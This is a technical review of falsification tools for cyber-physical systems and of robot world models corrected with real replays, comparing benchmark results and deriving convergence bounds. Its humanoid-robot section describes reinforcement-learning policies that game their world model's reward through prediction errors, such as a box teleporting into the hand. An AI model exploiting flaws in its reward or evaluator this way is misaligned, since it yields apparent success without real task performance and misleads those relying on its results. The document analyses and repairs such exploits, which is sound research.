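When replay refutes a counterexample, NNFal, the neural falsifier in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, only removes that point from the search and leaves its network unchanged. Comparing it with the retraining loop therefore seems like a natural way to test what retraining adds.

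The network takes a starting state, an input signal and a time, and predicts the state at that time. It never uses its own predictions as inputs, so its errors can't build up from step to step. But it needs recordings made in advance to learn how every run unfolds. The researchers used between 50,000 and 33.6 million recorded points per system, and training took from a few minutes to more than four hours.

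NNFal searches the network with methods for finding mistakes in image classifiers. The fastest of these in the tests was projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps that bring the predicted state closer to the unsafe set. If a step takes the input outside its allowed range, the method moves it back to the edge of that range. NNFal can also call Nnenum, a program that verifies neural networks.

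Nnenum was much faster on one problem with two water tanks, taking about 4 seconds while gradient descent took almost 17 minutes. But Nnenum ran out of time on the two hardest navigation problems, where gradient descent found failures in 5 of 10 attempts on one and 7 of 10 on the other.

NNFal found failures in 14 of the 37 problems it was tested on. It could not attempt 13 of the others because it can only check whether a system enters an unsafe set of states, not whether it meets a requirement such as "return to the target within two seconds". It found failures in 58% of the 24 problems it could attempt.

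In seven of the 14 solved problems, the first counterexample from gradient descent was real in every successful attempt. In the other seven, NNFal first had to discard one to five refuted counterexamples. So removing individual points can be sufficient when the network was trained on enough data. The runs on the ten unsolved problems timed out, ran out of memory or hit a software error. It is unclear from the results whether the search got stuck in the network or kept finding refuted counterexamples close to ones already removed.

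The same paper describes a second tool, DTFal, that does retrain its surrogate. The surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the starting state and inputs that ends in a predicted robustness value. DTFal picks the branch with the lowest prediction and runs random inputs from that branch on the simulator. If too few runs fail, it adds the runs to its data and builds a new tree. DTFal solved 33 of the 37 problems, including 23 of the 24 that NNFal could attempt.

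Retraining may not explain this difference, since the experiments allowed DTFal to retrain only once. DTFal also predicts a single number instead of the system's behaviour, and it tries many simulator runs in a promising region where NNFal tries one. Any of these could explain why DTFal did better. To isolate the effect of retraining, the researchers would have had to run one tool twice with the same surrogate, search method and number of simulator runs, retraining it after refuted replays in only one of the two.

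The reported times are also hard to compare because DTFal's include collecting data and building the tree, while NNFal's exclude training the network. The researchers justify this by noting that a network can be reused for any number of specifications, while a tree works for only one. This justification is more reasonable when a user has many specifications to check than when they have only one.

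### FalConN: one full round

FalConN needs much less data to start with. Kötz and colleagues begin with one random run of their floating magnet.

Their main specification sets how quickly the magnet must follow a requested height between 1 and 3. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the requested height, so it ranges from 0.035 to 0.095. Whenever the magnet is outside the tolerance, it has two seconds to get back within it and must then stay there for one second. The rule applies from second 1 to second 37.

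The first round goes as follows:

1. FalConN requests a height of either 1 or 3, chosen at random every 5 seconds. The simulator records the magnet's position every 0.01 seconds.
2. A small neural network learns to predict the magnet's acceleration from its current state and the requested height. A numerical solver turns the predictions into a whole trajectory, and training adjusts the network until this trajectory matches the recording.
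3. A genetic algorithm looks for a short formula that gives the same accelerations as the network. It keeps the formulas that fit best, and recombines and alters them over many generations.
4. An optimiser uses the formula to choose the requested heights that give the lowest robustness value.
5. FalConN replays these requested heights on the simulator. If the simulator doesn't fail, FalConN goes back to step 2 with the new run added to its data.

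The network in step 2 is a neural differential equation, which predicts a rate of change instead of the next state. FalConN trains it for a fixed time. Most training programs stop when the error on held-out data begins to rise, but here that data would require extra simulator runs.

The formula in step 3 gives the optimiser the exact derivatives it needs. Optimising the network directly would avoid the errors introduced by translating it into a formula, but Kötz and colleagues expect this to be much harder. The genetic algorithm also samples the network's predictions outside the recorded states, since the optimiser is likely to search there. It excludes logarithms and square roots because the optimiser might give them a negative number and crash.

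A formula can match the accelerations well and still produce a poor trajectory, because small errors add up. FalConN therefore simulates every candidate formula and picks the one whose trajectory is closest to the recordings. In one case, the formula that best matched the accelerations had a complexity score of 30, but one with a score of 23 gave a better trajectory.

Step 4 needs another approximation. A robustness value consists of nested minima and maxima, which have sharp corners where derivatives don't exist. FalConN replaces the maximum of the values a₁ to aₘ with the smooth function

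(1/k) log(e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ)),

and treats the minimum in a similar way. The larger k is, the closer this comes to the true maximum. Kötz and colleagues use k = 2, which is quite rough. If two values are equal, the function exceeds them by (log 2)/2, or about 0.35, several times the magnet's tolerance. The smoothed value can still guide the optimiser towards a failure, but its sign is unreliable near zero, so FalConN uses a separate program to calculate the exact value after the replay.

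### What FalConN achieved with ten runs

Kötz and colleagues repeated each search ten times, with at most ten runs per search. They tested the main specification, a version of it with a 4% tolerance, and a third specification that describes how the magnet should overshoot and settle in its first three seconds. FalConN found violations of the first two in every repetition, within four rounds. It found violations of the third in 6 of 10 repetitions, after 4.8 runs on average.

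The table compares FalConN with other tools that could also choose the shape of the input. The other tools' figures come from the report on the 2024 ARCH competition, and Kötz and colleagues didn't rerun those tools. Each entry gives the number of successful repetitions out of ten and the average number of runs in the successful ones.

| Tool | 3% tolerance | 4% tolerance | Settling |
|---|---|---|---|
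| FalConN | 10 (3.0 runs) | 10 (2.4 runs) | 6 (4.8 runs) |
| FReaK | 10 (2.0 runs) | 10 (30.9 runs) | 10 (192.3 runs) |
| Moonlight | 10 (26.8 runs) | no figure | 9 (142.7 runs) |
| Random inputs | 10 (38.6 runs) | no figure | no figure |
| ARIsTEO | 5 (133.4 runs) | 0 | 0 |

(Moonlight fits a model of the robustness value, not of the system. The counter in FalConN's algorithm starts after the first random run, so its true totals may be one higher.)

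According to the paper's abstract, FalConN needs "orders of magnitude fewer experiments" than methods without a model of the system. FReaK has such a model, and FalConN's advantage over it depends on the specification. FReaK was slightly better with the 3% tolerance but needed about 13 times as many runs as FalConN with the 4% tolerance. On the settling specification, FReaK always found a failure, while FalConN stopped after ten runs without finding one in four of its ten repetitions. If an engineer restarted FalConN after every failed search, it would need an estimated (6 × 4.8 + 4 × 10)/6, or about 11.5, runs per failure found. That is far below FReaK's 192.3, although an estimate from ten repetitions is imprecise.

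ARIsTEO did worse than random inputs on the easiest specification. An inaccurate surrogate can repeatedly steer the search to the wrong region of inputs, while random sampling keeps trying different ones.

The competition also has a version in which the rules fix the shape of the input. Kötz and colleagues list the same FalConN results there, even though FalConN's inputs were not restricted to that shape. FalConN could set a new value every 0.2 seconds, or 200 values over a 40-second run, so its results are not directly comparable with those of tools that followed the rules.

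This freedom affects the kind of failure the search finds. For the first two specifications, FalConN's counterexamples change the requested height so often that the magnet never has time to settle. No controller can make a magnet follow arbitrarily fast changes, so an engineer might limit how often the request may change instead of redesigning the controller. The replay confirms that the system breaks the specification, but a person still has to decide whether the system or the specification is at fault.

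FalConN's results are weaker evidence for retraining than they first appear. Kötz and colleagues say that when a search needed more than one round, it was usually because the optimiser had failed to find a proper solution, not because the network had made a wrong prediction. The averages for the first two specifications fit this explanation. Any run that breaks the 4% version also breaks the 3% version, so the 3% version can't be harder to break, yet FalConN took longer on it. New data may still have helped, since each retrained network gives the optimiser a different problem. But restarting the optimiser from a different point might have worked just as well, without another simulator run.

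All of these results come from one system, the magnet. Kötz and colleagues chose it because it was the only system in the competition with several specifications and no switching between modes, such as gears. They leave systems that switch modes to future work.

### Learned models against direct search

The competition's other systems allow a broader comparison of learned models with direct search. In 2024, participants ran their own tools and submitted inputs, and the organisers checked that these inputs broke the specifications. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait et al., 2025) describes an edition with two procedures for generating inputs and a public archive that lets anyone repeat the checks.

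*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* reproduces the 2024 results for 20 benchmarks. The table shows the average number of runs in successful repetitions for a selection of these benchmarks. Where fewer than ten repetitions succeeded, the number is in brackets. The ARIsTEO column shows the better of its two versions, and the last column gives the best result among the tools that don't model the system's behaviour.

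| Benchmark | FReaK | ARIsTEO | Best without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars, simple specification (CC1) | 3.0 | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| Line of cars, nested specification (CC4) | 1,349.9 | none | 680.0 (7) |
| Line of cars, extra specification (CCx) | 1,723.6 (7) | 610.4 (9) | 228.0 |
| Transmission, engine speed (AT2) | 2.2 | 15.1 | 6.5 |
| Transmission, engine and vehicle speed (AT6a) | 24.6 | 156.6 | 61.1 |
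| Transmission, fourth gear (AT54) | 103.0 | 47.9 | 18.4 |
| Fuel control (AFC29) | 3.1 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| Fuel control (AFC33) | none | none | none |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | none | none | 21.0 |

FReaK needed the fewest runs on 11 of the 20 benchmarks. These include all six transmission benchmarks about speed, where it usually led by a factor of three or more. On a twelfth benchmark, CC4, it was the only tool that succeeded in all ten repetitions.

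FReaK never had the best result on the four gear benchmarks, which require the transmission to stay in a gear for 2.5 seconds after entering it. Its linear model may explain this, because linear models are poorly suited to predicting jumps from one whole number to another. These jumps would also be a reason to expect FalConN to do poorly, since its formulas describe smooth motion.

ARIsTEO's results are more mixed. One of its two versions came close to FReaK on AFC29 and needed slightly fewer runs than FReaK on one of the gear benchmarks. On several other benchmarks, a good direct search was faster.

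A learned model does not always save simulator runs. On the CCx benchmark, FReaK, which uses one, failed in three of ten repetitions and needed more than 1,700 runs when it succeeded. Several tools without a learned model succeeded in all ten repetitions, the best of them after 228 runs on average. Each wrong prediction uses a simulator run, so a model that stays wrong in the important region can use more runs than it saves.

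The run counts also leave out the time spent fitting and searching the model, so they don't show which tool is faster on an ordinary simulator. An extra hour of computing is worthwhile if it avoids a single run of the satellite simulator. But if each run takes only a second, a direct search may have tried thousands of inputs before the network is trained.

FReaK and ARIsTEO have no successes on the F-16 benchmark, in which an automatic system must keep an aircraft from hitting the ground for 15 seconds. NNFal also failed, timing out in one mode and running out of memory in the other. Moonlight succeeded every time, after 21 runs on average. The paper counts every blank in its table as a failure, but Moonlight has no entry for any of the other 19 benchmarks, which suggests that some blanks mark problems a tool never attempted.

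None of the competition's tools in the table broke the AFC33 specification. The paper reports that DTFal broke it in all ten repetitions, after an average of 21 runs. This may be a real advance, but 21 runs is surprisingly few for a problem that no other tool in the table solved, and it is the same figure as DTFal's on the much easier AFC29. Because the paper added DTFal's results to the competition's table itself, it would be worth checking DTFal's AFC33 inputs under the competition's rules.

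## What happened when the loop was run with learned world models on physical robots?

The four falsification tools replay their counterexamples on simulators. Amigo and colleagues used a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it above a table. Their world model predicts the robot's camera images from its commands, and they trained the robot's policy (its controller) entirely inside that model. They repaired the model using policies that had learned to exploit its errors.

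### How a policy finds errors in its world model

In the humanoid study, each practice attempt starts from 32 recorded camera frames. The world model then generates the next 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds, without further input from the real robot. A part of the model called the reward head scores each image by whether it looks like part of a successful demonstration, and reinforcement learning changes the policy in small steps to earn higher scores.

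This process does not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. If the model predicts that the box flies into the hand, the resulting image can score as well as one that follows a proper grasp. The wrong prediction may also be easier to trigger. Suppose an untrained policy manages a proper grasp in 1 of 10 attempts, while a certain arm movement makes the box jump into the hand in 5 of 10. The arm movement gets five times as much reward, so training leads the policy to use it increasingly often in place of the proper grasp.

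The policy also trains in the model for much longer than the recordings last, which gives it many chances to encounter the model's errors. Amigo and colleagues trained it for 4 million steps in the model, which would take about 111 hours on the robot at ten steps per second. The model itself learned from 20.9 hours of recordings.

In one of the two exploits shown, the policy moves the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleports into its grip. In the other, the hand stays at a distance and the box moves towards it, as if an "invisible force" were pulling it.

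The first exploit may have occurred because the hand in the recordings usually holds the box when it is in a lifting pose. If so, the model can predict the recordings well by learning that the pose and the held box go together. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *World Models Dream of Success* that when the data contains only one action for each situation, a model can fit every outcome without learning what a different action would have caused.

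### Seven rounds on the humanoid

The repair has four steps:

1. Train a policy in the current world model and find one that earns its reward by exploiting an error.
2. Run this policy on the real robot and record the images and commands.
3. Take the model trained on the original recordings and fine-tune it for 3,000 updates on those recordings plus everything collected in the repair rounds so far. Train a new reward head as well.
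4. Train a policy in the repaired model, and repeat.

The second step is a closed-loop replay because the policy reacts to the real camera images. When the box doesn't jump into the hand as the model predicted, the recording captures the situation the model got wrong, with the hand in a lifting pose and the box still on the table.

The original recordings are 16.5 hours of "play data", in which the robot moves around and handles objects without a fixed task. The seven rounds added 4.4 hours.

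| Round | Hours added | Total added | Share of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.28 | 12% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.28 | 17% |
| 6 | 0.72 | 4.00 | 20% |
| 7 | 0.43 | 4.43 | 21% |

Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained model in every round, so changes from earlier rounds don't accumulate, and the play data in the mix limits forgetting. Each round takes fairly little computing time, with 3,000 updates compared with the 52,000 listed for training the part of the model that predicts what happens next. Most of the effort goes into running the robot.

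The hours recorded per round rise until the fifth round and then fall. The paper gives no explanation of how the researchers chose how long to record in each round or why they stopped after seven, so we can't conclude from the fall that the policies were running out of errors to exploit.

People also searched for errors by controlling the robot inside the model's predictions with a virtual reality headset. When they found situations that the model predicted badly, they recorded more data in those situations. A person may notice errors that reinforcement learning isn't rewarded for finding, such as an object that looks wrong. Because the researchers used both methods, the seven rounds alone don't account for the final model's quality.

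After the last round, a policy trained in the model, with no training on the real robot, lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on that robot.

### False successes and false failures

The exploits are false successes, in which the model predicts that the robot lifts the box but the real robot doesn't. In the braking example, the model made the opposite error and predicted a crash that didn't happen. The loop can handle both errors in the same way. If the specification were "the box never leaves the table", a lift in the model would be a network counterexample, and a real run in which the box stayed on the table would refute it.

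Retraining a model on crashes that it predicted but that didn't happen on replay can make it predict safety too often. Retraining it mostly on lifts that it predicted would succeed but that failed could have the opposite effect, making it predict failure for good grasps.

False successes can be the more dangerous kind of model error, because a search for predicted crashes misses them. Training a policy could find these errors if the reward penalized collisions, because the policy would then earn more reward from movements whose collisions the model fails to predict. The humanoid study rewarded lifting the box and did not verify a specification, so it provides little evidence about errors that affect only safety.

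### How much did the repair help?

The paper shows images from the two exploits before and after the repair, and in the repaired model the box no longer teleports or slides towards the hand. It doesn't report how many errors each round removed or how many new ones appeared. It also doesn't report how often the unrepaired model's policies lifted the real box, so there is no baseline for the 8 successes.

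The researchers also didn't compare the results with those from untargeted data, so some or all of the improvement might have come from having 27% more data. To measure the benefit of exploiting policies, they could have recorded another 4.4 hours of ordinary play, fine-tuned the same pretrained model on it for the same number of updates, and trained a policy in the resulting model.

The other methods tested on the robot give only indirect evidence. A policy that copied 231 human demonstrations, about 43 minutes of recordings, succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts without a world model. With ten attempts each, this is indistinguishable from 8 of 10. PPO, a second reinforcement learning method, trained in the same repaired model but succeeded only once. So a repaired model isn't enough on its own, although the result doesn't show whether PPO exploited the model's remaining errors or learned less well.

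Amigo and colleagues also trained policies in a smaller, less accurate world model, and those policies failed in all ten attempts on each of three robot tasks. This supports the idea that model quality matters, but the test changed the type of model and not the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the repair either.

### Retraining on every real run

*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison between a world model that keeps learning from the robot and one that doesn't. A two-armed robot learned three tasks: pulling wooden blocks out of a tower without toppling it, tossing a ball into a bucket, and sliding stones towards a target against a human opponent.

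Rollback uses its world model to try several different actions from a moment in a recorded attempt and generate what follows each one. A separate network classifies each imagined attempt as a success or failure, and the policy learns to prefer actions whose continuations succeed more often. A wrong prediction can mislead this search in the same way as on the humanoid. If a block stays upright in the model when it should topple, the network classifies the attempt as a success and the policy learns a bad action.

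The robot keeps running the latest policy, and all its attempts, successful or not, go into the training data. Unlike in the humanoid study, the researchers don't look for a policy that exploits an error before they collect data. The system also doesn't wait for the prediction error to pass a threshold, as some safety filters do. Each update trains a small set of added weights for 400 steps, then takes 100 steps to make the model faster to run.

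To test the effect of these updates, Luo and colleagues also trained policies with the world model frozen after its initial training. The table shows success rates on the real robot, along with those of a method that learns from real attempts without a world model.

| Task | Trials per method | No world model | Frozen world model | Updated world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blocks | 150 | 56.0% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
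| Tossing a ball | 90 | 25.6% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Sliding stones | 135 | 51.1% | 52.6% | 64.4% |

For the ball and the stones, nearly all of the improvement over using no world model came from updating the model. For the blocks, the frozen model alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement. Perhaps the initial recordings already covered most of what happens when the robot pulls out a block, while a small error in a throw changes where the ball lands.

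Across all three tasks, the policies succeeded in 227 of 375 trials with updates and 192 of 375 without, a difference of 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 16). The interval covers only chance variation between trials. Because the paper reports one result for each version, some of the difference could also come from one training run going better than another. This is still the most direct evidence here that correcting a world model with real runs improves a physical robot's performance, but it doesn't show whether targeted runs would have helped more.

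The updated model also predicted images better. When both models were given the recorded actions from 64 real stone-sliding episodes, the updated model's average pixel error was 13.0, compared with 19.5 for the frozen model. In one episode, the frozen model predicted that a stone would move from the centre of the target to its edge, which would have changed the score, but the real stone lay still. However, the updated model had trained on these 64 episodes, so part of its advantage may come from memorising them.

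Luo and colleagues also checked for false successes by running the recorded actions from eight failed attempts at removing a block through the updated model, five times each. The judge classified none of the 40 imagined runs as successful. This is reassuring, but the test used only actions that had already failed in reality, and the model may have trained on those attempts. A policy optimised to exploit the model would be a harder test.

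### Using the model only near real runs

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage from wrong predictions by keeping the world model close to recorded runs. A robot arm practises tasks such as pressing a toaster button or inserting a block into a hole, and a person steps in when necessary. The world model, which is a video model, takes each real run, changes the actions slightly and predicts what would have happened. The policy learns from both real and predicted runs, but predicted runs make up at most 30% of each training batch. As real runs accumulate, the system uses them to retrain the whole world model, again without first checking whether the model's predictions were wrong.

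The retraining made the predicted images much more accurate. On held-out segments of real runs, a model trained only on human demonstrations had a PSNR of 10.3, and one also trained on the robot's own runs had a PSNR of 29.7. PSNR is a logarithmic score on which 10 more points means a tenfold smaller squared error, so the second model's squared error was nearly 90 times smaller. However, there were only 20 demonstrations per task, so the second model had much more data, and its training data also resembled the test more closely. The comparison shows that demonstrations alone were inadequate here, but not that runs chosen for their errors are better than other runs.

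The average success rate over five tasks was 82%, compared with 56% for the same kind of robot learning without a world model. (The paper's abstract gives an improvement of 28%, but its table gives about 26 percentage points.) This difference measures the combined benefit of the world model and a method for using its predictions. Xue and colleagues didn't test the policy with a world model that never learned from the robot's runs, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from correcting the model with those runs.

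The WorldSample paper compares its method with WMPO, which trained its policy almost entirely on predicted runs from the same corrected world model. WMPO succeeded in 69% of attempts on average. It did well on simple tasks, but on the hardest, moving a ring from one peg to another, it succeeded in 23% of attempts, compared with 42% for WorldSample. Even a corrected model can be accurate enough to produce short variations on real runs but not accurate enough to replace practice on the robot.

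### Failures made on purpose

The studies so far do not show which real runs are best for correcting a false success. Xu and colleagues tested this more directly with a method called CureWM. It starts from a successful recording and changes the actions from some point on, for example by loosening the grip, tilting the wrist or releasing the object early. They run the changed actions, record whether the robot still succeeds, and fine-tune the world model on the new successes and failures together with the original data. Because the training data includes different actions from the same situation, the model has to learn how the action affects the outcome.

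Two evaluations used a physical arm that had to pick up and place a cup, with 15 failed action sequences in each. A prediction counted as a false success if it resembled a recording of the successful run more than one of the failed run. A model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations made 27 false successes in 30. A CureWM model made 10, and a second, separately trained one made 12. In nearly every pair, both CureWM models also scored the successful actions better than the failed ones, so they hadn't simply learned to predict failure every time.

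In simulation, the researchers compared training on failures made by deliberately changing successful runs with training on new failures from ordinary policy runs. They kept the number of failures per task, the successful replays and the amount of training the same. The models predicted a value for each attempt, and a useful model should give successful attempts higher values than failed ones. The average gap between successful and failed attempts was 0.124 with the changed runs and only 0.014 with the ordinary failures.

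This suggests that the humanoid study might have gained more from each hour by recording, for each failed exploit, a successful attempt from the same starting position. The comparison isn't exact, because an exploiting policy fails where the model is known to be wrong, while an ordinary policy may fail in ways the model already predicts.

The simulated tests also show why the false-success rate is a poor measure on its own. On one set of tasks, CureWM reduced false successes from 80% to 30% of failed attempts, but the share of successful attempts that it wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%. On another set, only 2.5% of failed attempts were false successes, but the model also predicted failure for 99.4% of the successful attempts.

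Better predictions didn't always give better actions. In one simulated kitchen, a single network predicted outcomes and chose the robot's actions. After 5,000 steps of training on failed and successful grasps, it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. After 20,000 steps, it was back up to 26. A loop that retrains such a network should test its actions as well as its predictions.

### Unsafe behaviour found in a video model

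Google DeepMind has used a world model to look for unsafe behaviour in robot policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. To create a dangerous scene, they edited a photograph of the robot's table instead of arranging real objects. They then ran a policy inside the model for eight seconds.

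In the chosen scenes, the danger depends on how the robot carries out an instruction. In one, a person's hand is near a red block, and the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" In the model, the gripper touches the hand as it reaches for the block. In another, a pair of scissors lies on an open laptop, and the robot closes the laptop without removing them, which could break the screen.

The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved unsafely there too, so both predictions described in the paper were correct. But the paper doesn't report how many unsafe behaviours the model predicted in total, how many of them the researchers tested on the robot, or whether any failed to occur. Published examples are seldom a random sample, and even if these two were, two confirmations out of two would be compatible with as few as 16% of the model's predictions being true,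 at the 95% confidence level.

The paper also reports more than 1,600 real trials, but these tested whether the model could predict how often policies succeed at ordinary tasks and in altered scenes. The model ranked eight policies well. In one comparison of different changes to a scene, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. A model can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about a particular run, so these trials don't show how much to trust a predicted accident.

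The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, which is a reason to expect false failures. If the model predicts success in 40 of 100 attempts and the robot succeeds in 60, at least 20 of the 60 predicted failures are false. The paper doesn't report retraining Veo on such cases, but it does show one kind of error that could cause them, in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

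This is the opposite of the humanoid study, where the errors tended to make the robot look too successful. The difference may arise because the DeepMind policies learned from real demonstrations and had no chance to adapt to Veo's mistakes, whereas the humanoid's policies earned reward for exploiting errors in their own world model.

The model and the robot may both fail, but for different reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with simulators and with 400 runs of a real humanoid. In one illustration, the robot drops a cloth in the reference run, but the model predicts that it tries to pick up the basket instead. A replay that records only "failed" would confirm the prediction, and an engineer might then work on the robot's planning when the fault lies in its grip.

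On the benchmark's simulated two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurs were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The benchmark also uses pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changes sharply, for instance because a basket has been moved. The models understated the change in 95% of these tests. A search inside such a model could therefore miss a small change that makes a reliable robot fail.

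*RedVLA* (2026) counted unsafe behaviour in trials with a real robot arm. The arm succeeded more than 90% of the time at three simple tasks, such as placing a cup on a bowl. The researchers then put a knife on the target object and cups in the arm's path. In ten trials of each task, the arm grasped the knife or knocked over the cups more than 80% of the time. This rate shows how reliably the behaviour recurs in scenes chosen to provoke it. To find out how many of a world model's warnings are true, researchers would also have to report the scenes where they expected unsafe behaviour and the robot did nothing wrong.

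## Does retraining on refuted counterexamples converge?

Amigo and colleagues repaired their humanoid's world model seven times, and Kötz and colleagues allowed FalConN at most ten runs per search. The researchers chose when to stop in both cases, so their results don't show whether the loop would ever have finished by itself. "Converge" can also mean at least three things here:

- The loop halts, because after finitely many rounds the network has no counterexamples left.
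- The network's error shrinks everywhere.
- The network's error shrinks only where the search looks.

In the braking example, the loop can halt while the network wrongly predicts a deceleration of 20 m/s² for a vehicle at 12 m/s, because that error makes the vehicle look safer and never produces a counterexample. The network can also be accurate everywhere without the loop halting, because in a near miss, such as the one with the wall at 39.5 m, even a small error makes it predict a crash that doesn't happen. The third meaning of convergence is the most realistic to expect, since all the new data comes from replays of predicted failures.

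### A condition that makes the loop halt

None of the tools described so far relies on the following elementary argument. Suppose the real system is deterministic, with next state g(s, a), and the network predicts f(s, a). The replay starts from the same state as the counterexample and uses the same inputs.

Suppose also that the network's single-step error is at most ε at every point on the real run. The network's Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly its predictions can change: for two states a distance D apart, the predictions are at most L × D apart. After one step, the predicted and real trajectories differ by at most ε. In the second step, the network can stretch this difference to Lε and add a new error of up to ε. After T steps, the trajectories therefore differ by at most

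ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

For L = 0.5, this never exceeds 2ε. For L = 1, it is Tε, and for L = 1.1 and 50 steps it is about 1,164ε.

Suppose a replay refutes a counterexample, and the real run stays further from every unsafe state than the formula's bound. The network's run reached an unsafe state, so the two runs differed by more than the bound. The single-step error must therefore have been greater than ε somewhere on the real run.

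The engineers store the recording, including that point, and retrain. Suppose every retrained network has an error of at most η at every stored point, where η is smaller than ε. Let K be the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the real system, this time for the state and input together. Between two points a distance D apart, the network's error can change by at most K × D. The next refuted counterexample exposes a point with an error above ε, so that point must be more than

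(ε − η)/K

from every stored point.

With ε = 0.1, η = 0.02 and K = 0.8, this distance is 0.1. We scale the variables so that all states and inputs fit in a cube with sides of length 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any one variable. If we cut the cube into cells with sides of 0.1, no two points in a cell are more than 0.1 apart, so each cell can supply at most one new point. The loop can therefore have at most 10ᵈ refutations, where d is the number of state variables and inputs. That is 100 for d = 2 and a million for d = 6. A million replays would take 137 years at 20 a day.

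Each refutation uses up part of a finite supply, so the argument works the same way as the limit on an automaton's mismatches. But the limit is a worst case, and engineers could do better with a planned grid. Recording one step in the middle of each cell with sides of 0.2 would bring the error to 0.1 or less everywhere. This takes 5ᵈ steps, which is 25 for d = 2 and 15,625 for d = 6. The loop makes sense when it stops long before its limit, which it can do because it skips regions where the network predicts no failure. It also doesn't require starting the machine from every point on a grid, which may be impossible. But it guarantees a small error only near the recordings.

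The argument doesn't cover near misses, so the loop may keep finding false counterexamples among them. It also covers only the number of replays, and between replays the program still has to finish refining its abstraction. The method of Clarke and colleagues stops because the number of states is finite, which isn't true of a network with continuous states.

### Do neural networks meet the condition?

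Engineers can check whether the network fits every stored point by running it on all the recordings and looking at the largest error instead of the average. Machine learning ordinarily tolerates some errors on the examples, while formal synthesis, which constructs programs from precise specifications, looks for a program that agrees with all of them. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe this as one of the main differences between the two. Engineers can often train a large network until its largest error is small, but they have to check it again after every round because old errors can return.

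A bounded Lipschitz constant is harder to guarantee. In the braking example, correcting the network at 25 m/s could leave an error of 2.5 m/s² at 24 m/s. Retraining on the next replay could move the same error to 24.5 m/s, then 24.75 m/s, and so on. Each network fits all the recordings but still predicts a false crash between two of them. The slope between the last corrected point and the new error doubles each time, from 2.5 to 5 to 10, so the process can continue forever within a range of 1 m/s.

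To prevent this, engineers can limit how much each layer of the network may stretch its input during training. For common types of network, the product of these limits bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. But if the bound is too low, the network can't fit the steep parts of the real system's behaviour. Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. If a robot's hand moves a fraction of a millimetre further, it may knock over a box that it would otherwise have missed. Near such a contact, K is infinite and the argument gives no limit.

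The value K = 0.8 is also optimistic. Two cars parked a metre apart are still a metre apart one step later, so the real system's constant is at least 1, and an accurate network's will be about the same. With K = 2, the distance between new and stored points falls to 0.04 and the limit for d = 6 rises to 25⁶, about 244 million. A network that predicts the change in state does better, because the unchanged part cancels out when we compare the network with the real system, and K then depends only on how steeply the predicted and real changes vary. L still includes the unchanged part, so errors can build up over a long run.

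Random disturbances weaken the argument further. If they shift each next state by at most ν, the new point is guaranteed to be at least (ε − η − 2ν)/K from the stored ones. A disturbance of 0.02 halves this guaranteed distance in the original example, which raises the limit for d = 6 from a million to 64 million. At 0.04 the guaranteed distance is zero, so the argument gives no limit.

Hidden variables prevent convergence. If the data doesn't record whether the road is wet or dry, any single prediction of the vehicle's braking is off by at least 1.5 m/s² in at least one of the two conditions, and no amount of training can bring η below that.

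The limit is also too large to be useful for most world models that predict images. If a model compresses each image into 100 numbers, the limit is at least 10¹⁰⁰. The exposed points all lie on real runs, so only states that the machine can reach count toward the limit. These states may fill a much smaller part of the space, but it is hard to know how much smaller.

### The eluder dimension

The covering argument assumes only that the network and the system are smooth, so every small region could contain a separate error. If engineers know the form of the system's equations, a recording in one place can rule out errors far away. For example, two exact measurements determine a straight line everywhere.

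Russo and Van Roy introduced a measure of this in 2013, called the eluder dimension. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, extended it to models that predict a system's next state. It applies to a fixed class of models, such as all linear ones. A new point x depends on earlier points x₁ to xₙ at scale ε if any two models f and h in the class that satisfy

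|f(x₁) − h(x₁)|² + … + |f(xₙ) − h(xₙ)|² ≤ ε²

also satisfy |f(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε. In other words, models that nearly agree on the old points must nearly agree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no point depends on the points before it, at some fixed scale of ε or more.

Suppose the true system belongs to the class, and engineers keep the set of all models that fit the recordings well enough. If the network and the true system are both in this set and the network's prediction is off by more than ε, then two models in the set disagree by more than ε at that point. Osband and Van Roy prove that such disagreements can occur at most

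(4β/ε² + τ) × d_E

times along the real runs. Here d_E is the eluder dimension at scale ε, and τ is the number of steps in a run, which matters because the model learns nothing new until the run ends. The number β says how well a model has to fit: the squared differences between its predictions and those of the best-fitting model, summed over all recorded points, may be at most β.

For a linear model that predicts one number from six features, with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, Osband and Van Roy's formula gives an eluder dimension of at most about 200 at ε = 0.1. With β = 0.01 and runs of 50 steps, at most about 11,000 predictions can be off by more than 0.1. Using twelve features would roughly double this limit, whereas going from 6 to 12 dimensions in the covering argument raises its limit from a million to a trillion.

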